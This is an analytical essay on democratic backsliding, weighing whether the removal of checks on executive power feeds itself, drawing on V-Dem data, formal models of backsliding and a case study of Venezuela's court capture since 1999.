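# Democratic backsliding as a self-reinforcing removal of checks on power

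## What democratic backsliding is, and what it would mean for it to feed itself

Democratic backsliding is the weakening of democratic institutions by the people elected to run them. Hugo Chávez in Venezuela, Viktor Orbán in Hungary and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in Turkey are among the best-known cases. Each came to power by winning an election, then spent years weakening the courts, broadcasters and other bodies that could have stopped him, while continuing to hold elections.

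Safeguards are lost one at a time, and each loss may make the next easier. A government that controls the courts has less to fear when it attacks the press, and one that controls the press has less to fear from voters. If this is right, backsliding feeds itself. It is a separate claim that backsliding can reach a point after which nobody can stop it. A country's losing many safeguards in a row doesn't establish either claim.

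### Backsliding, coups and stolen elections

Much later work on democratic backsliding starts from a definition by the political scientist Nancy Bermeo. *On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo, 2016) defines it as any state-led weakening or elimination of the political institutions that sustain an existing democracy. This broad definition covers generals and monarchs as well as presidents, and most of the article divides it into distinct types. A narrower sense, in which elected leaders do the damage, has since become common.

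Three of Bermeo's six varieties had become rarer by 2016. In a classic coup, soldiers or other state elites illegally oust the sitting executive. In an executive coup, an elected leader suspends the constitution and takes power in one sweep, as Alberto Fujimori did in Peru in 1992. Bermeo counts five executive coups in the 1990s and only one in a democracy, in Niger, between 2000 and 2013. The third is blatant fraud on election day, such as stuffing ballot boxes or falsifying the count, which an election observer quoted by Bermeo said only "amateurs" commit.

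The varieties that persisted or spread are harder to identify. Coup leaders now usually promise a quick return to elections. Incumbents manipulate elections months before polling day, by keeping rivals off the ballot or packing the electoral commission. In the third variety, executive aggrandizement, elected executives weaken the checks on their own power "one by one", without a change of executive and more slowly than in a coup. For Bermeo, its defining feature is that every change is either put to some sort of vote or decreed by a freely elected official, so the leader can present it as what the voters asked for.

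Bermeo interprets the shift as a rational response to incentives. Foreign governments cut aid after illegal seizures of power, and election monitors made crude fraud riskier, so ambitious politicians moved to methods that outsiders find hard to punish. Huq and Ginsburg (2018), two American constitutional lawyers, similarly distinguish sudden "reversion" to autocracy from gradual "retrogression", and conclude that the risk of reversion has fallen while the risk of retrogression has risen.

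### Checks, and what it means to capture one

A check is any person, body or rule that can block, expose or reverse what the executive does. Political scientists sort checks by who does the controlling. Horizontal accountability is control by other state bodies: a court strikes down a decree, or an auditor refuses to sign off a ministry's accounts. When a local newspaper reports that a road contract went to the minister's brother-in-law, that is diagonal accountability, the kind that media and civil society exercise. Vertical accountability belongs to voters and parties, and its everyday form is a town voting out its mayor. (Formal models of backsliding use a similar division: Grillo and colleagues sort them by whether the constraint in question is vertical or horizontal.)

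A leader can abolish a check on power. Venezuela's 1999 constitution, for example, abolished the Senate. A leader can also capture a check, bringing it under executive control while leaving it formally in place. A 2014 Turkish law gave the justice minister power to appoint members of the council that oversees judges, and control of the board that disciplines them. The courts stayed open, but according to Bermeo, more than three thousand sitting judges lost their posts within six months.

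Capture appeals to governments partly because it is less visible than abolition, but also because it lets them use the institution's powers. Abolishing a senate only stops it from blocking bills. The judges of a captured court can still annul laws, disqualify candidates and settle election disputes, and they can now do so on the government's behalf.

### Control by lawful means

The political scientist Javier Corrales coined the phrase "autocratic legalism" for the way Chávez and his successor, Nicolás Maduro, did this. *Autocratic Legalism in Venezuela* (Corrales, 2015) breaks it into the use, abuse and non-use of the law.

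Use means passing laws, by the proper procedure, that shift power to the executive. Corrales notes that the autocratic part is often one clause buried among others that benefit citizens. Venezuela's laws on communal councils gave neighbourhood bodies public money and a role in local services, which won supporters. The same laws required the councils to work with the central state, let them supersede elected mayors in many matters, and did not require competitive elections for their members.

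Abuse means enforcing the law selectively. The government fined unfriendly newspapers and denied them the foreign currency they needed to buy paper, and at least 37 had to cut their circulation. Non-use means ignoring the law, above all at elections, where Corrales counted more than 45 types of irregularity over sixteen votes.

Kim Lane Scheppele, a scholar of constitutional law, took up the phrase and emphasized the first element. *Autocratic Legalism* (Scheppele 2018) argues that the new autocrats copy individual rules from democracies in good standing and leave out whatever made those rules safe. Electoral districts are the clearest example. In the United States, politicians draw district boundaries to suit themselves, but through fifty separate state processes, with districts of nearly equal population and some review by judges. Germany lets districts vary by up to 15 percent above or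 below the average size, but then allocates party-list seats so that the final result matches the national vote. A government that combines the American freedom to draw boundaries with the German tolerance on size, and drops both countries' safeguards, can decide whose supporters live in which district and make a vote in the smallest district count for about a third more than a vote in the largest (115 divided by 85). It can then answer objections by saying that the Americans and the Germans do the same.

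Erdoğan and Orbán each enlarged their country's constitutional court while also giving it many more cases to hear. Critics at the time could not tell whether the new judges were meant to pack the court or to handle the extra work, and Scheppele thinks the two leaders intended this ambiguity.

Democracies change their election and media laws all the time, so if no single measure is damning, an observer may end up diagnosing autocratic legalism from the result. Bermeo concedes that proving a bad purpose is often difficult, and adds that some of the institutions under attack were not very democratic to begin with. To identify autocratic legalism, Scheppele looks for a sustained attack on the bodies whose job is to constrain the leader. That seems a reasonable warning sign, though it becomes visible only after several measures. Corrales's third element is plain illegality, so the phrase "every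 step was lawful" fits Venezuela less well than it fits Scheppele's model.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The weakest claim about a series of such measures is that they are cumulative, meaning that each loss remains when the next one occurs. Showing this requires a dated list of measures and evidence that nobody repealed the early ones. The measures can even do more damage together than the sum of what each would do alone, as with the electoral rules above. But a claim about their combined damage leaves open whether passing one measure made it easier to pass another.

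A process is self-reinforcing if each completed step raises the chance that the next one succeeds. Backsliding plausibly works this way. Haggard and Kaufman (2021), in *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding*, argue that small, incremental abuses divide and disorient the opposition, which should leave it weaker against the next abuse. But self-reinforcement is much harder to show than the accumulation of abuses, because it requires comparing a government that has just captured a court with the same government had it tried and failed, and the second case can't be observed.

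Comparing different governments does not solve the problem, as a made-up example shows. Suppose half of all would-be autocrats are strong and succeed at any given step nine times in ten, while the other half are weak and succeed three times in ten. Suppose also that success at one step does not change anyone's odds at the next. Then 60 percent of first attempts succeed. Three quarters of the would-be autocrats who get through the first step are strong, so 75 percent of second attempts succeed. For third attempts, the figure is 84 percent. The success rate climbs as it would if the process fed itself, but only because more of the weak drop out at each step.

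In 2010 Orbán's party, Fidesz, won 68 percent of the seats in Hungary's parliament with 53 percent of the vote. The parliament had one chamber and could amend the constitution with a single two-thirds vote, so Fidesz held most of the power it needed to remove checks from the first day. One would expect such a government to have a long string of later successes whether or not the early steps helped the later ones.

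Better evidence would be a measure that a captured court or electoral body let through and an independent one would have stopped. Corrales makes such a claim in a separate chapter on Venezuela, where he says the regime drew its later restrictions from the courts and electoral system it had captured. But the 2015 article also offers another explanation. The ruling party's share of the presidential vote fell from 63 percent in 2006 to 51 percent in April 2013, and a party that can no longer win people over has more reason to repress them. That would explain why Maduro attempted more repression, but it doesn't show that his attempts were more likely to succeed.

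If an early step alarms people and makes the next one harder, that is evidence against self-reinforcement. Poland's government attacked the Constitutional Tribunal and then the ordinary courts, but in 2017 protests led the president to veto two of the government's three judicial bills.

The strongest claim is that backsliding is irreversible, meaning that nothing is left that could undo the steps. A regime's survival for ten or twenty years is weak evidence for this, since plenty of regimes look permanent until they fall. Proving it would require showing either that no means of recovery remains, including elections, splits in the ruling party and mass protest, or that no country at a comparable stage has ever recovered. A single recovery is enough to refute the claim for that country. Leaders can make recovery slow and difficult through entrenchment, which means arranging rules, terms of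 office or assets to outlast a lost election. A successor may then have to spend years fighting holdover officials, but may still succeed.

Scholars have leaned both ways on whether backsliding can be reversed, sometimes within one article. Scheppele warned in 2018 that publics would find these leaders "impossible to remove" once the constitutional system was gone, and used Hungary as the archetype. In the same essay, she acknowledged that some countries pull back and that some regimes might later see a democratic rebirth. Hungarian voters removed Orbán's government in April 2026. Bermeo was more hopeful and argued that power "can be clawed back" as long as some electoral competition survives, citing the Venezuelan opposition's capture of a legislative supermajority in 2015. Captured courts later overruled the new parliament, which weakens her example.

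*Democracy in Trouble* compares countries where democracy survived an incumbent's attacks with similar countries where it did not. The incumbents in both groups attacked much the same targets, usually the media, civil society and the judiciary. Where democracy survived, they had made serious blunders that lost them office. If that is right, a leader's mistakes may matter more than how far he has got, which is hard to reconcile with a process that runs on its own once started. However, the finding rests on a handful of paired cases, and it is easy to attribute a leader's defeat to mistakes in hindsight.

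### The world picture at the end of 2025

Most of the cross-national numbers on backsliding come from Varieties of Democracy, or V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. It draws on more than 4,200 scholars and country experts and measures 202 countries and territories on over 600 attributes of political life, such as how hard a government tries to censor the media. V-Dem combines these attributes into indices that run from 0 to 1, with margins of uncertainty. The Electoral Democracy Index covers the quality of elections and the freedoms of speech, media and association around them. The Liberal Democracy Index adds the rule of law, civil liberties and the constraints that courts and parliament place on the executive, so it covers most of horizontal accountability. The indices rely on expert judgements, and researchers dispute how far to trust them.

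*Democracy Report 2026*, V-Dem's latest annual survey (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. Twenty-one countries are so close to the line between the two that the number of democracies could be anywhere from 74 to 95. About 74 percent of the world's people live in autocracies, and 7 percent in liberal democracies.

The report's headline is that democracy has fallen back to its 1978 level, which is true for the average person. India and the United States weigh very heavily in that measure because of their large populations. The level for the average country is back to that of 1995, about 10 percent below its 2012 peak. The report emphasizes the per-person measure because democracy is rule by the people, so it matters how many people enjoy it. The country average is more useful for judging how backsliding unfolds inside countries.

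Forty-four countries were "autocratizing" in 2025 and 18 were democratizing. Autocratizing is a wider term than backsliding, since it includes dictatorships that are getting harsher. V-Dem records an episode of autocratization when small yearly declines add up to more than 0.1 on its electoral index. Governments increased media censorship in 32 of the 44 countries and repression of civil society in 30. Staffan Lindberg, V-Dem's founding director, considers the current wave worse than the one in the 1930s in length, scope and magnitude. He also finds it slower and typically less violent, according to the analysis site Re: Russia.

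Executive aggrandizement is usually gradual, but it has been fast in the United States. Nord and colleagues find that the country's score for legislative constraints on the president fell by a third in 2025 alone, while comparable declines elsewhere have typically taken about a decade. The electoral parts of its democracy score have held steady so far.

The number of autocratizing countries has fallen from 50 in 2021, but not every country that left the list recovered. Brazil and Poland did, while Russia and Turkey settled into stable autocracy. V-Dem defines a U-turn as a decline closely followed by, and linked to, a recovery, and 10 of the 18 improving countries are U-turns. The 2026 report classifies Hungary as an electoral autocracy still in decline, but its data stop in December 2025, four months before the Hungarian election.

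## Why removing one check can make the next easier to remove

Suppose a government must take five steps to remove the checks on its power, and at each step some court, newspaper or committee has a 50 percent chance of blocking it. If the steps don't affect one another, the government completes all five about 3 percent of the time (0.5 multiplied by itself five times). Now suppose each success halves the chance that the next step is blocked, from 50 percent to 25, then to 12.5, and so on. The government then completes all five about 30 percent of the time. The numbers are made up, but the example illustrates how much the outcome can depend on whether each step makes the next one easier.

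Early resistance is also more effective than late resistance in this example. With the halving, a government that gets past the first step has a 60 percent chance of completing the other four. Suppose its opponents can raise the chance of blocking a step by 25 percentage points, but only once. Doing so at the first step cuts the government's overall chance of success from 30 percent to 15 percent, while doing so at the last step cuts it only to 22 percent.

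The example takes for granted that success breeds success. Political scientists have tried to explain why it would, often with formal models, which are simplified games in which a leader, a court and the voters each do what is best for them given what the others will do. Grillo, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Theories of Democratic Backsliding*, review most of the recent ones. (All four reviewers helped build at least one of the models they discuss.)

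### An incumbent who gets harder to vote out

Luo and Przeworski (2023), in *Democracy and its Vulnerabilities*, ask why people who stand to lose from backsliding don't react in time. In their model, the only check is the voters' ability to remove the incumbent, which is also the only reason voters value democracy. In each period, the incumbent decides whether to take a step that tilts elections in his favor, and the voters decide whether to keep supporting him. He stays in office if they do, and even if they don't, he stays with probability φ, which represents the advantage he has built up so far.

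At the start φ, the chance that the incumbent stays in office when voters want him out, is zero. After a step of backsliding, φ(t) is a random number ψ (psi) between φ(t−1) and 1. Without a step, φ doesn't change. Luo and Przeworski don't specify a distribution for ψ. If every value in the range is equally likely, each step closes half of the remaining gap to 1 on average. The expected chance that hostile voters can remove the incumbent then falls from 1 to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 over three steps.

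Under the same assumption, if voters reject an incumbent at every election and he takes one step before each, he survives the first election 50 percent of the time, the first two 42 percent of the time and the first three 39 percent. The figure levels off at about 37 percent (exactly 1/e), so voters who fail to remove him at the first election have only about a one in four chance of ever doing so. This is partly a selection effect, because incumbents who survive the first election tend to be those whose first step happened to work well.

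Voters may let an incumbent start removing checks when the challenger would give them worse policy. In the model, policies lie on a line with the voters at 0 and the incumbent between 0 and 1. Each period brings a new challenger, who either agrees with the voters or is an extremist at −1, further from them than the incumbent is. Keeping the incumbent instead of an extremist gives voters better policy now, but it also makes him harder to replace later, when a challenger who agrees with them may come along.

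Backsliding happens in two opposite situations. Voters may knowingly let a very popular incumbent tilt the system because they expect most challengers to be worse and don't much value the chance to replace him. A very unpopular incumbent faces voters who will oppose him whoever the challenger is. Restraint gains him nothing, so he tilts the system because it is his only hope of staying in office. Voters expect this, which gives them even more reason to oppose him. Luo and Przeworski call the first situation "populism" and the second "polarization" in the working-paper version.

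Luo and Przeworski find that democracy is safe from backsliding when opposing politicians are neither very attractive nor very unattractive to citizens. They add that citizens must let the more appealing incumbents gain some security in office. Presumably, an incumbent who expects voters to turn on him whatever he does has no reason to hold back.

The model shows that an incumbent can become almost impossible to remove even if voters are neither foolish nor deceived. It is not evidence that backsliding feeds itself, because it assumes that φ never falls.

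Some data fit the assumption. In *La mecánica del retroceso democrático*, a lecture to Mexico's electoral authority, Przeworski (2023) cites his own count of elections worldwide between 1788 and 2008. Governments won 82 percent of elections where there was no independent electoral body and 69 percent where there was one. But he argues that rulers tend to give up control of elections when they fear mass unrest. Governments that faced an independent body may therefore have already been weaker, which may explain some of the 13-point gap.

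### A court that grants a little more each time

In *Executive Absolutism*, Howell, Shepsle and Wolton (2023) model an executive who keeps asking a court for more authority. The court is independent and powerful. Nobody packs or threatens it, and a single ruling against the executive ends her attempts for good. Even so, the court is always willing to grant her more authority.

The court gives way because it cares whether the executive can deal with emergencies. It would want the executive to act only in a crisis, but it has to rule before it knows whether one will occur. If it thinks a crisis likely enough, it prefers giving the executive some extra authority to giving it none.

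Each new power the court grants then reduces what a later refusal can achieve. Suppose a president asks for the power to hold suspects for seven days without charge, and the court agrees. If she later asks for fourteen days and the court refuses, she still keeps the seven. Grillo and colleagues identify this fallback to the last granted limit as the key to the escalation. Refusing now protects less than it would have at the start, but the court still worries about being unprepared for a crisis.

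In the model, "self-reinforcing" means that each approval by the court makes a larger claim acceptable, one the court might have refused if the executive had made it at the start. The court's approval rate can't rise, because it approves every claim. The 2020 version of *Executive Absolutism* concludes that "separated powers cannot permanently constrain individual ambitions".

That conclusion seems too strong for real constitutions. In Grillo and colleagues' version, the limits on the executive only widen. But if a power expired after six months, a court or parliament could restore the old limit by declining to renew it. The escalation also depends on the court expecting to agree with the executive reasonably often. Grillo and colleagues point out that the court is more likely to refuse when the two disagree more, so polarization among elites, which most writers consider a danger, helps in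 this case.

Extra authority can also change how people vote. In a 2018 model by Howell and Wolton, also covered in the review, powers that the incumbent gains by changing the law pass to whoever wins the next election. Voters who lean towards the incumbent then have more to fear from a challenger, who would inherit those powers and push policy the other way, so they rally to the incumbent even though he created the danger. This works only if voters care a lot about policy. If they don't, the incumbent does better to stretch his powers informally, which is easier, though a court can sometimes block it.

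### When only one party can tilt the rules

Governments might hold back from removing checks because they expect to be in opposition one day. Helmke, Kroeger and Paine (2022), as summarized by Grillo and colleagues, model this as mutual deterrence. In their model, two parties have equal chances in a fair election, and whichever is in office can tilt the rules in its favor, for instance by redrawing electoral districts. Each party refrains as long as the other does. After the first violation, both tilt the rules whenever they can from then on.

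The truce can hold only if neither party is able to tilt the rules so far that the temptation becomes too great, and if both can tilt them by a similar amount. Suppose tilting the rules raises a governing party's chance of re-election from 50 to 75 percent. If both parties do it, each still governs half the time in the long run, as under fair elections, but a spell in office lasts four terms on average instead of two. The party that breaks the truce gains only from being the first to tilt the rules. If only one party can tilt them, it governs two thirds of the time, and its rival has no way to retaliate.

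In the model, each party's ability to tilt the rules is fixed, but in practice a government may be able to change it. A party with enough seats to amend the constitution alone, as Fidesz had in 2010, can write rules that a successor with an ordinary majority can't change. This tilts the next election and also takes away the rival's means of retaliating, which leaves little to deter further steps.

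### Voters who cannot tell a reformer from an autocrat

In Luo and Przeworski's model, voters know what they are agreeing to. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (Chiopris, Nalepa and Vanberg, 2025) drops this assumption. In its model, a government proposes an institutional reform, such as new powers over the courts, and voters don't know why it wants them. It may be an "ideologue", who needs the powers to get his policies through, or a "closet autocrat", who also wants power for its own sake. The autocrat can hide by proposing exactly what the ideologue would, the largest reform voters will tolerate, so that voters learn nothing from the proposal. They find out which type they have only after re-electing the government, when it has the new powers and can use them for other things.

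The review by Grillo and colleagues gives enough detail to work out how large a reform voters will tolerate in a simplified version of the model. Let β be the amount of policy change voters want, on a scale from 0 to 1, and α the probability they assign to the government being a closet autocrat. A government with a reform of size ρ uses it to the full. Voters then lose (ρ − β)² because policy misses their ideal, plus ρ² if the government is autocratic. If they throw the government out, policy stays where it was and they lose β². They therefore keep the government as long as (ρ − β)² + αρ² ≤ β², which simplifies to ρ ≤ 2β/(1 + α).

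Voters who want a change of 0.4 and see a 10 percent chance that the government is a closet autocrat accept reforms of up to 0.73. If their suspicion rises to 50 percent, that limit falls to 0.53. If they instead want half as much change and their suspicion stays at 10 percent, it falls to 0.36. In this example, the desire for change affects the limit more than distrust of the government does. This fits Nalepa's point, in a talk covered by The Stanford Daily's *‘Voters would not knowingly support an autocrat,’ professor says* (2021), that polarized preferences make a country more vulnerable to closet autocrats even if its citizens oppose authoritarianism.

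Chiopris and colleagues also ran a survey experiment in Poland and report clear support for the model. Such an experiment can show how voters respond to doubts about a government's motives, but not how much those doubts contributed to backsliding in Poland or elsewhere. Jelnov and Senkov, in *Democratic backsliding in times of crisis*, apply a similar idea to emergencies, when a restriction may be a sensible response or the beginning of authoritarian rule.

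Whether voters are fooled or consent knowingly matters because better information helps only those who are fooled. Przeworski thinks many people, in some countries a majority, knowingly tolerate violations of democratic rules to get policies they want, citing Milan Svolik's survey work on polarized voters. Both explanations could be true of different voters in the same country.

Voters depend on other checks for better information, and the government may already have captured those. *Propaganda, Alternative Media, and Accountability in Fragile Democracies* (2019) models a country where the government may control the mainstream media and the alternative media may be unreliable. Voters realize that praise for the government could be propaganda. But if they think the alternative outlets are "crying wolf", they ignore the warnings and re-elect a leader who is subverting democracy.

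In a hypothetical example, a voter thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the government is dismantling democracy. She then reads a warning in an outlet that always reports a real threat and raises a false alarm 5 percent of the time when there is none. By Bayes' rule, her estimate should rise to 90 percent. If the outlet instead raised false alarms half the time, her estimate should rise to only 46 percent. A government that captures the trusted broadcasters and leaves independent only the outlets that often raise false alarms therefore also weakens voters as a check, without banning any newspapers. This is probably the most direct link in the literature between losing one check and losing another.

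Attacking an oversight body's reputation may work as well as capturing it. The University of Chicago's *When oversight is contested, citizens are less likely to hold incumbents accountable* reports Robert Gulotty and Zhaotian Luo's finding that citizens may doubt an oversight body's motives for criticizing once its standing is in dispute. Citizens may also doubt the opposition's warnings, since the opposition gains office if people believe them. In a 2021 model by Miller, which Grillo and colleagues review, voters who are very ready to defend democracy can make it less stable, because they tempt the opposition to raise false alarms and the incumbent responds with more attempts to seize power.

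In two other models in the review, leaders manage voters' fears. In Gratton and Lee's model, voters accept an authoritarian leader when they think a security threat is likely enough. Once in office, he censors the news to keep them afraid, and he may stay in power long after informed voters would have removed him. In Grillo and Prato's model, a leader attacks democratic rules, lets voters expect the worst, and then partly backs down. If voters are relieved enough, he ends up more popular than if he had never attacked the rules.

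### Small steps and a divided opposition

In *Backsliding*, a study of sixteen countries, Haggard and Kaufman argue that dismantling checks gradually itself strengthens the executive and leaves its opponents disoriented and disorganized. In their account, polarization first weakens the political centre. An autocrat then wins office and a legislative majority, and removes checks step by step.

A government has reason to remove safeguards one at a time, because each removal may provoke too few people to stop it. In a simple example, each of ten safeguards has a separate group of 50,000 people who would march to defend it, and the government backs down if 200,000 people are on the streets. One bill abolishing all ten safeguards brings out 500,000 people and fails. Ten separate bills bring out 50,000 people each, and all of them pass. But the tenth bill is no easier to pass than the first. For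 backsliding to reinforce itself, the early bills must also weaken the opposition.

Haggard and Kaufman believe that removing one check can make the next easier to remove, and disagreement among the government's opponents is a plausible reason. A Carnegie Endowment commentary (2026) observes that people who want to defend democracy often can't agree on whether it is under threat. When changes come piecemeal and a compliant legislature approves them, it is hard to tell whether they are unrelated or parts of a single plan. Even professional observers can be slow to decide. In *Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman on Democratic Backsliding*, a 2021 interview with Democracy Paradox, Kaufman said that several organizations that rate democracies had gone quite a while without downgrading Hungary, although many close observers thought it had become authoritarian well before 2020.

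An older tradition, which Przeworski traces from Montesquieu to the political scientist Barry Weingast, expected citizens to unite against a government that violated the constitution. Weingast argued that a plain violation crosses a "bright line". Citizens would see it and act together, so the government, expecting this, would obey the constitution. But a leader who takes small, legal steps may never give citizens such a clear signal.

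To show the difficulty the opposition faces, Przeworski sorts a government's steps by whether they are legal and how they affect democracy. Some are flagrant violations, such as ignoring term limits. Others are so technical that few people notice. In Poland, bills from the government required hearings but bills from individual members of parliament did not, so the government avoided hearings by having its own members introduce its bills. Other measures are legal and can be justified as democratic, but still harm democracy. Erdoğan gave the vote to Turks living abroad, which looks like an extension of political rights, and won an overwhelming majority among those in Berlin. Some measures outrage the opposition but do not harm democracy, such as Turkey's loosening of restrictions on teaching the Quran in 2005. If the opposition calls these an attack on democracy too, fewer people may listen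 when it objects to a harmful measure.

Przeworski also suggests how stealth could lead to what Luo and Przeworski call "polarization". The damage from legal measures becomes visible only afterwards, so a government can gain more power than most people would have tolerated. Citizens then divide into those who support the government and those who oppose it, whatever it does. The government then has to keep backsliding, because it may lose if it stops.

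*How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025) assumes that people who openly confront norm-breakers can lose public support, by analogy with research showing that extreme protest tactics put people off. An opponent may then reasonably let a small violation pass.

The argument that incrementalism helps cause backsliding is stronger than the evidence for it. Haggard and Kaufman studied sixteen countries that all experienced backsliding, so their cases can't be used to estimate how often an early small step united the opposition and stopped the process. Przeworski concludes that nobody can yet say which sequences of moves and countermoves lead a government to succeed or fail, because governments attack different checks first, scholars disagree about which governments count as backsliding, and there are only some twenty to forty cases.

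### What the models leave out

Most of the models in Grillo and colleagues' review treat the ruling camp as a single person, but a 2023 model by Hollyer, Klašnja and Titiunik does not. In it, the leader's party can punish him for manipulating elections but hesitates if he is charismatic, because he is its best chance of winning. By the same reasoning, the party should become more likely to punish him as his appeal fades. The model does not cover a minister who leaves to found a rival party, or a businessman who starts to fund one. Such departures could undo advantages the ruling camp has built up over years, since the insiders take votes, money and knowledge with them.

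The models also leave out economic failure. In Luo and Przeworski's model, the incumbent's distance from the voters never changes, so he can't become unpopular by wrecking the economy. The models by Gratton and Lee and by Howell and colleagues do include crises, but only as emergencies that strengthen the case for executive power, and the executive never causes them. Weyland, in *Populism's Threat to Democracy*, compares populist governments in Europe and Latin America and finds that they destroy democracy only where institutions are already weak and the leader also has overwhelming support, thanks to an acute but solvable crisis or an extraordinary windfall. If he is right, backsliding depends partly on outside events and may stall when a windfall ends.

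Another weakness of the model is that an incumbent with φ at 0.9 survives nine times in ten whether voters mildly dislike him or detest him. Real electoral advantages depend on how many votes the incumbent gets. Rules that let a governing party keep its majority with 45 percent of the vote protect it at 47 percent but not at 40. Some advantages can also help the opposition. Hungary's system of giving extra seats to the largest party helped Fidesz in 2010, when it was in opposition. A model in which the incumbent's advantage only grows has trouble explaining a defeat like Orbán's in April 2026, after sixteen years in power, except as luck.

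According to Przeworski, a new government inherits the weakened limits on executive power but not the old government's partisan advantage. It can use the freedom this gives it to restore the checks or to carry on without them.

*Why Democracies Survive* finds that, over the past century, backsliding democracies have survived more often than they have broken down, and credits economic development and competition between parties. In *When Does Backsliding Lead to Breakdown?*, Cleary and Öztürk find from five countries that the opposition's choices during backsliding significantly affect the outcome. Neither finding rules out self-reinforcement. In the five-step example, each success halved the resistance to the next step, but the government still failed seven times out of ten, usually at the first step.

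## Venezuela from 1999: captured courts overrule an elected parliament

Chávez took office in February 1999 and died in 2013, but his movement still governs Venezuela, so it has had longer to remove checks than Orbán or Erdoğan. The country's highest court also gave written reasons whenever it overruled the parliament. Venezuela is therefore a good place to look for evidence that a step succeeded because the government had already captured a court, which is the kind of evidence hardest to find elsewhere.

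### A new constitution, then a new court

Chávez's opponents held most of the seats in Congress when he became president. He bypassed them by calling a constituent assembly, an elected body that writes a new constitution. *Dismantling the Judiciary and the Rule of Law in Venezuela* (2021), a hostile account, stresses that the constitution then in force did not provide for one. The Supreme Court at the time allowed a referendum on the idea anyway, and voters approved it.

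In the election to the assembly, each voter could choose several candidates, so estimates of the government's vote share run from just over half to about two thirds. Its candidates won more than 90 percent of the 131 seats. Besides writing a constitution, the assembly gave itself the power to dismiss judges and dissolved Congress and the old Supreme Court. It also appointed the twenty members of a new Supreme Tribunal, so its lopsided win in one election let the government choose who would sit on the highest court.

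Not everyone saw this as an attack on the courts at the time. Human Rights Watch notes that even Chávez's most ardent critics supported drastic measures to clean up a corrupt judiciary, and that the new constitution protected justices by requiring a two-thirds vote to impeach them. The new tribunal also did not always side with Chávez. In 2002 it declined to try officers accused of that year's failed coup.

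In May 2004 the government's majority passed a law enlarging the tribunal from 20 justices to 32. The law called for a two-thirds vote to appoint justices, but allowed a simple majority to do it if four sessions failed to produce two thirds. Chávez's coalition had a majority but not two thirds. Critics feared that a packed tribunal would settle any dispute over the August vote on recalling Chávez, as the Associated Press reported in News On 6's *Human Rights Watch urges Venezuela to halt court-packing scheme* (2004). But the assembly didn't appoint the new justices, seventeen including replacements, until 13 December, according to a US embassy report, WikiLeaks' *cable 04CARACAS3846*. The enlargement therefore can't explain how Chávez survived the recall vote, though it did shape later events.

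In May 2007 the government refused to renew the broadcast licence of RCTV, a popular television channel fiercely critical of Chávez, and gave its frequency to a new state channel. Two days before RCTV went off the air, the tribunal ordered it to hand over its transmitters for the new channel to use. The captured court had helped the government attack the media. But taking RCTV off the air didn't immediately make the government's next step easier. Students marched against the closure, and that December voters narrowly rejected a package of constitutional changes that included an end to presidential term limits.

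The constitution banned resubmitting a rejected reform during the same presidential term. Chávez held a second referendum on ending term limits in February 2009, this time as an "amendment" that also covered governors, mayors and legislators. The tribunal ruled that the ban did not apply, and he won with about 55 percent. If it had ruled the other way, Chávez could not legally have run again in 2012. The amendment later allowed Maduro to run for a third term in 2024.

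### What it cost to sign a petition against Chávez

The 1999 constitution also created a new check by letting voters recall elected officials. Once an official is past the middle of a term, a petition signed by 20 percent of registered voters forces a recall vote. After the failed coup, Chávez's opponents organized three petitions, and more than 4.7 million people signed at least one between late 2002 and the end of 2003. The tribunal overturned the approval of one petition. It also appointed an electoral council with a pro-government majority, which rejected another because people had signed it too early. The final petition forced the recall vote of August 2004, which Chávez won with 59 percent.

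The signatures were public, and a pro-government legislator posted the names on his website. Chávez warned on national television that history would record whoever signed. The names from the final petition also went into a computer program called Maisanta, which let officials enter anyone's identity number to see whether that person had signed. After the recall vote, copies of the program spread through the public sector.

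Hsieh, Miguel and colleagues (2009), in *The Price of Political Opposition*, used the same database to find out what happened to the signers. They matched it to Venezuela's national household survey by date of birth, sex and neighbourhood, which worked for about two thirds of the adults surveyed. The survey lost track of most households too quickly to follow individuals, so they compared signers as a group with non-signers as a group, year by year from 1997 to 2006. The gap between the groups stayed roughly constant until 2004. In 2005 and 2006, signers' earnings fell by about 5 percent relative to everyone else's, and their employment rate by 1.5 percentage points. (Hsieh and colleagues (2011), in the published version, put the fall in employment at 1.3 points.)

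Earnings dropped by between 7 and 9 percent among people who had signed the final petition. Non-signers with similar schooling, or in the same kinds of jobs, saw no such fall, which suggests that the loss did not come from the economy turning against educated workers, who were more likely to sign. People who signed only the earlier petitions are an even better comparison, because they too opposed Chávez but Maisanta did not list them. They had no measurable loss. The final petition's signers had already seen their earnings slip by about 3 percent in 2003 and 2004, so either some of the retaliation started before Maisanta was widespread or something else explains part of the loss.

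Signers also moved out of public employment and into informal work, which fits the stories of people fired after someone looked them up. A 2008 follow-up survey of 1,248 people adds a little support. About a tenth of the respondents who had changed jobs since 2002 gave political reasons, but that was fewer than twenty people.

Hsieh and colleagues measured how signing harmed people, but not how many others later decided against signing petitions, which one would need to know to say that the punishment weakened the check. Well over a million people signed in the opening stage of another opposition recall drive in 2016. Fear may have kept others from signing, but it alone hadn't made the recall unusable.

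### How the tribunal stripped the assembly of its powers

In September 2010 the ruling party won a majority in the National Assembly but fell short of two thirds. Before the new members took their seats, the outgoing assembly appointed nine justices, at least five of them former ruling-party deputies. This account and the one that follows come from *The Supreme Court of Justice of Venezuela* (Salinas Rivera and Andreu-Guzmán, 2017), a highly critical report for the International Commission of Jurists, a human-rights organization of judges and lawyers.

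On 6 December 2015, with the economy in deep trouble, the opposition won 112 of the assembly's 167 seats, just enough for a two-thirds majority, which could appoint the heads of the electoral council. Thirteen of the tribunal's justices retired early, and the outgoing majority replaced them in December. Two of the thirteen later told the new assembly that all of them had left under pressure. If they had stayed until their terms ended a year later, the opposition would have had a say in replacing them. The government already had many allies on the tribunal from earlier rounds of appointments, so the December appointments secured a capture that had mostly happened years before.

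On 30 December, six days before the new assembly met, the tribunal's Electoral Chamber took up a complaint about vote-buying in the state of Amazonas. The evidence was a recording on social media in which the governor's secretary seemed to discuss paying voters. Without having the recording tested, the chamber suspended the election of all four of the area's deputies, three from the opposition and one from the government side, until it could rule on the case. It still hadn't ruled a year and a half later. The suspension left the opposition with 109 seats, three short of what it needed.

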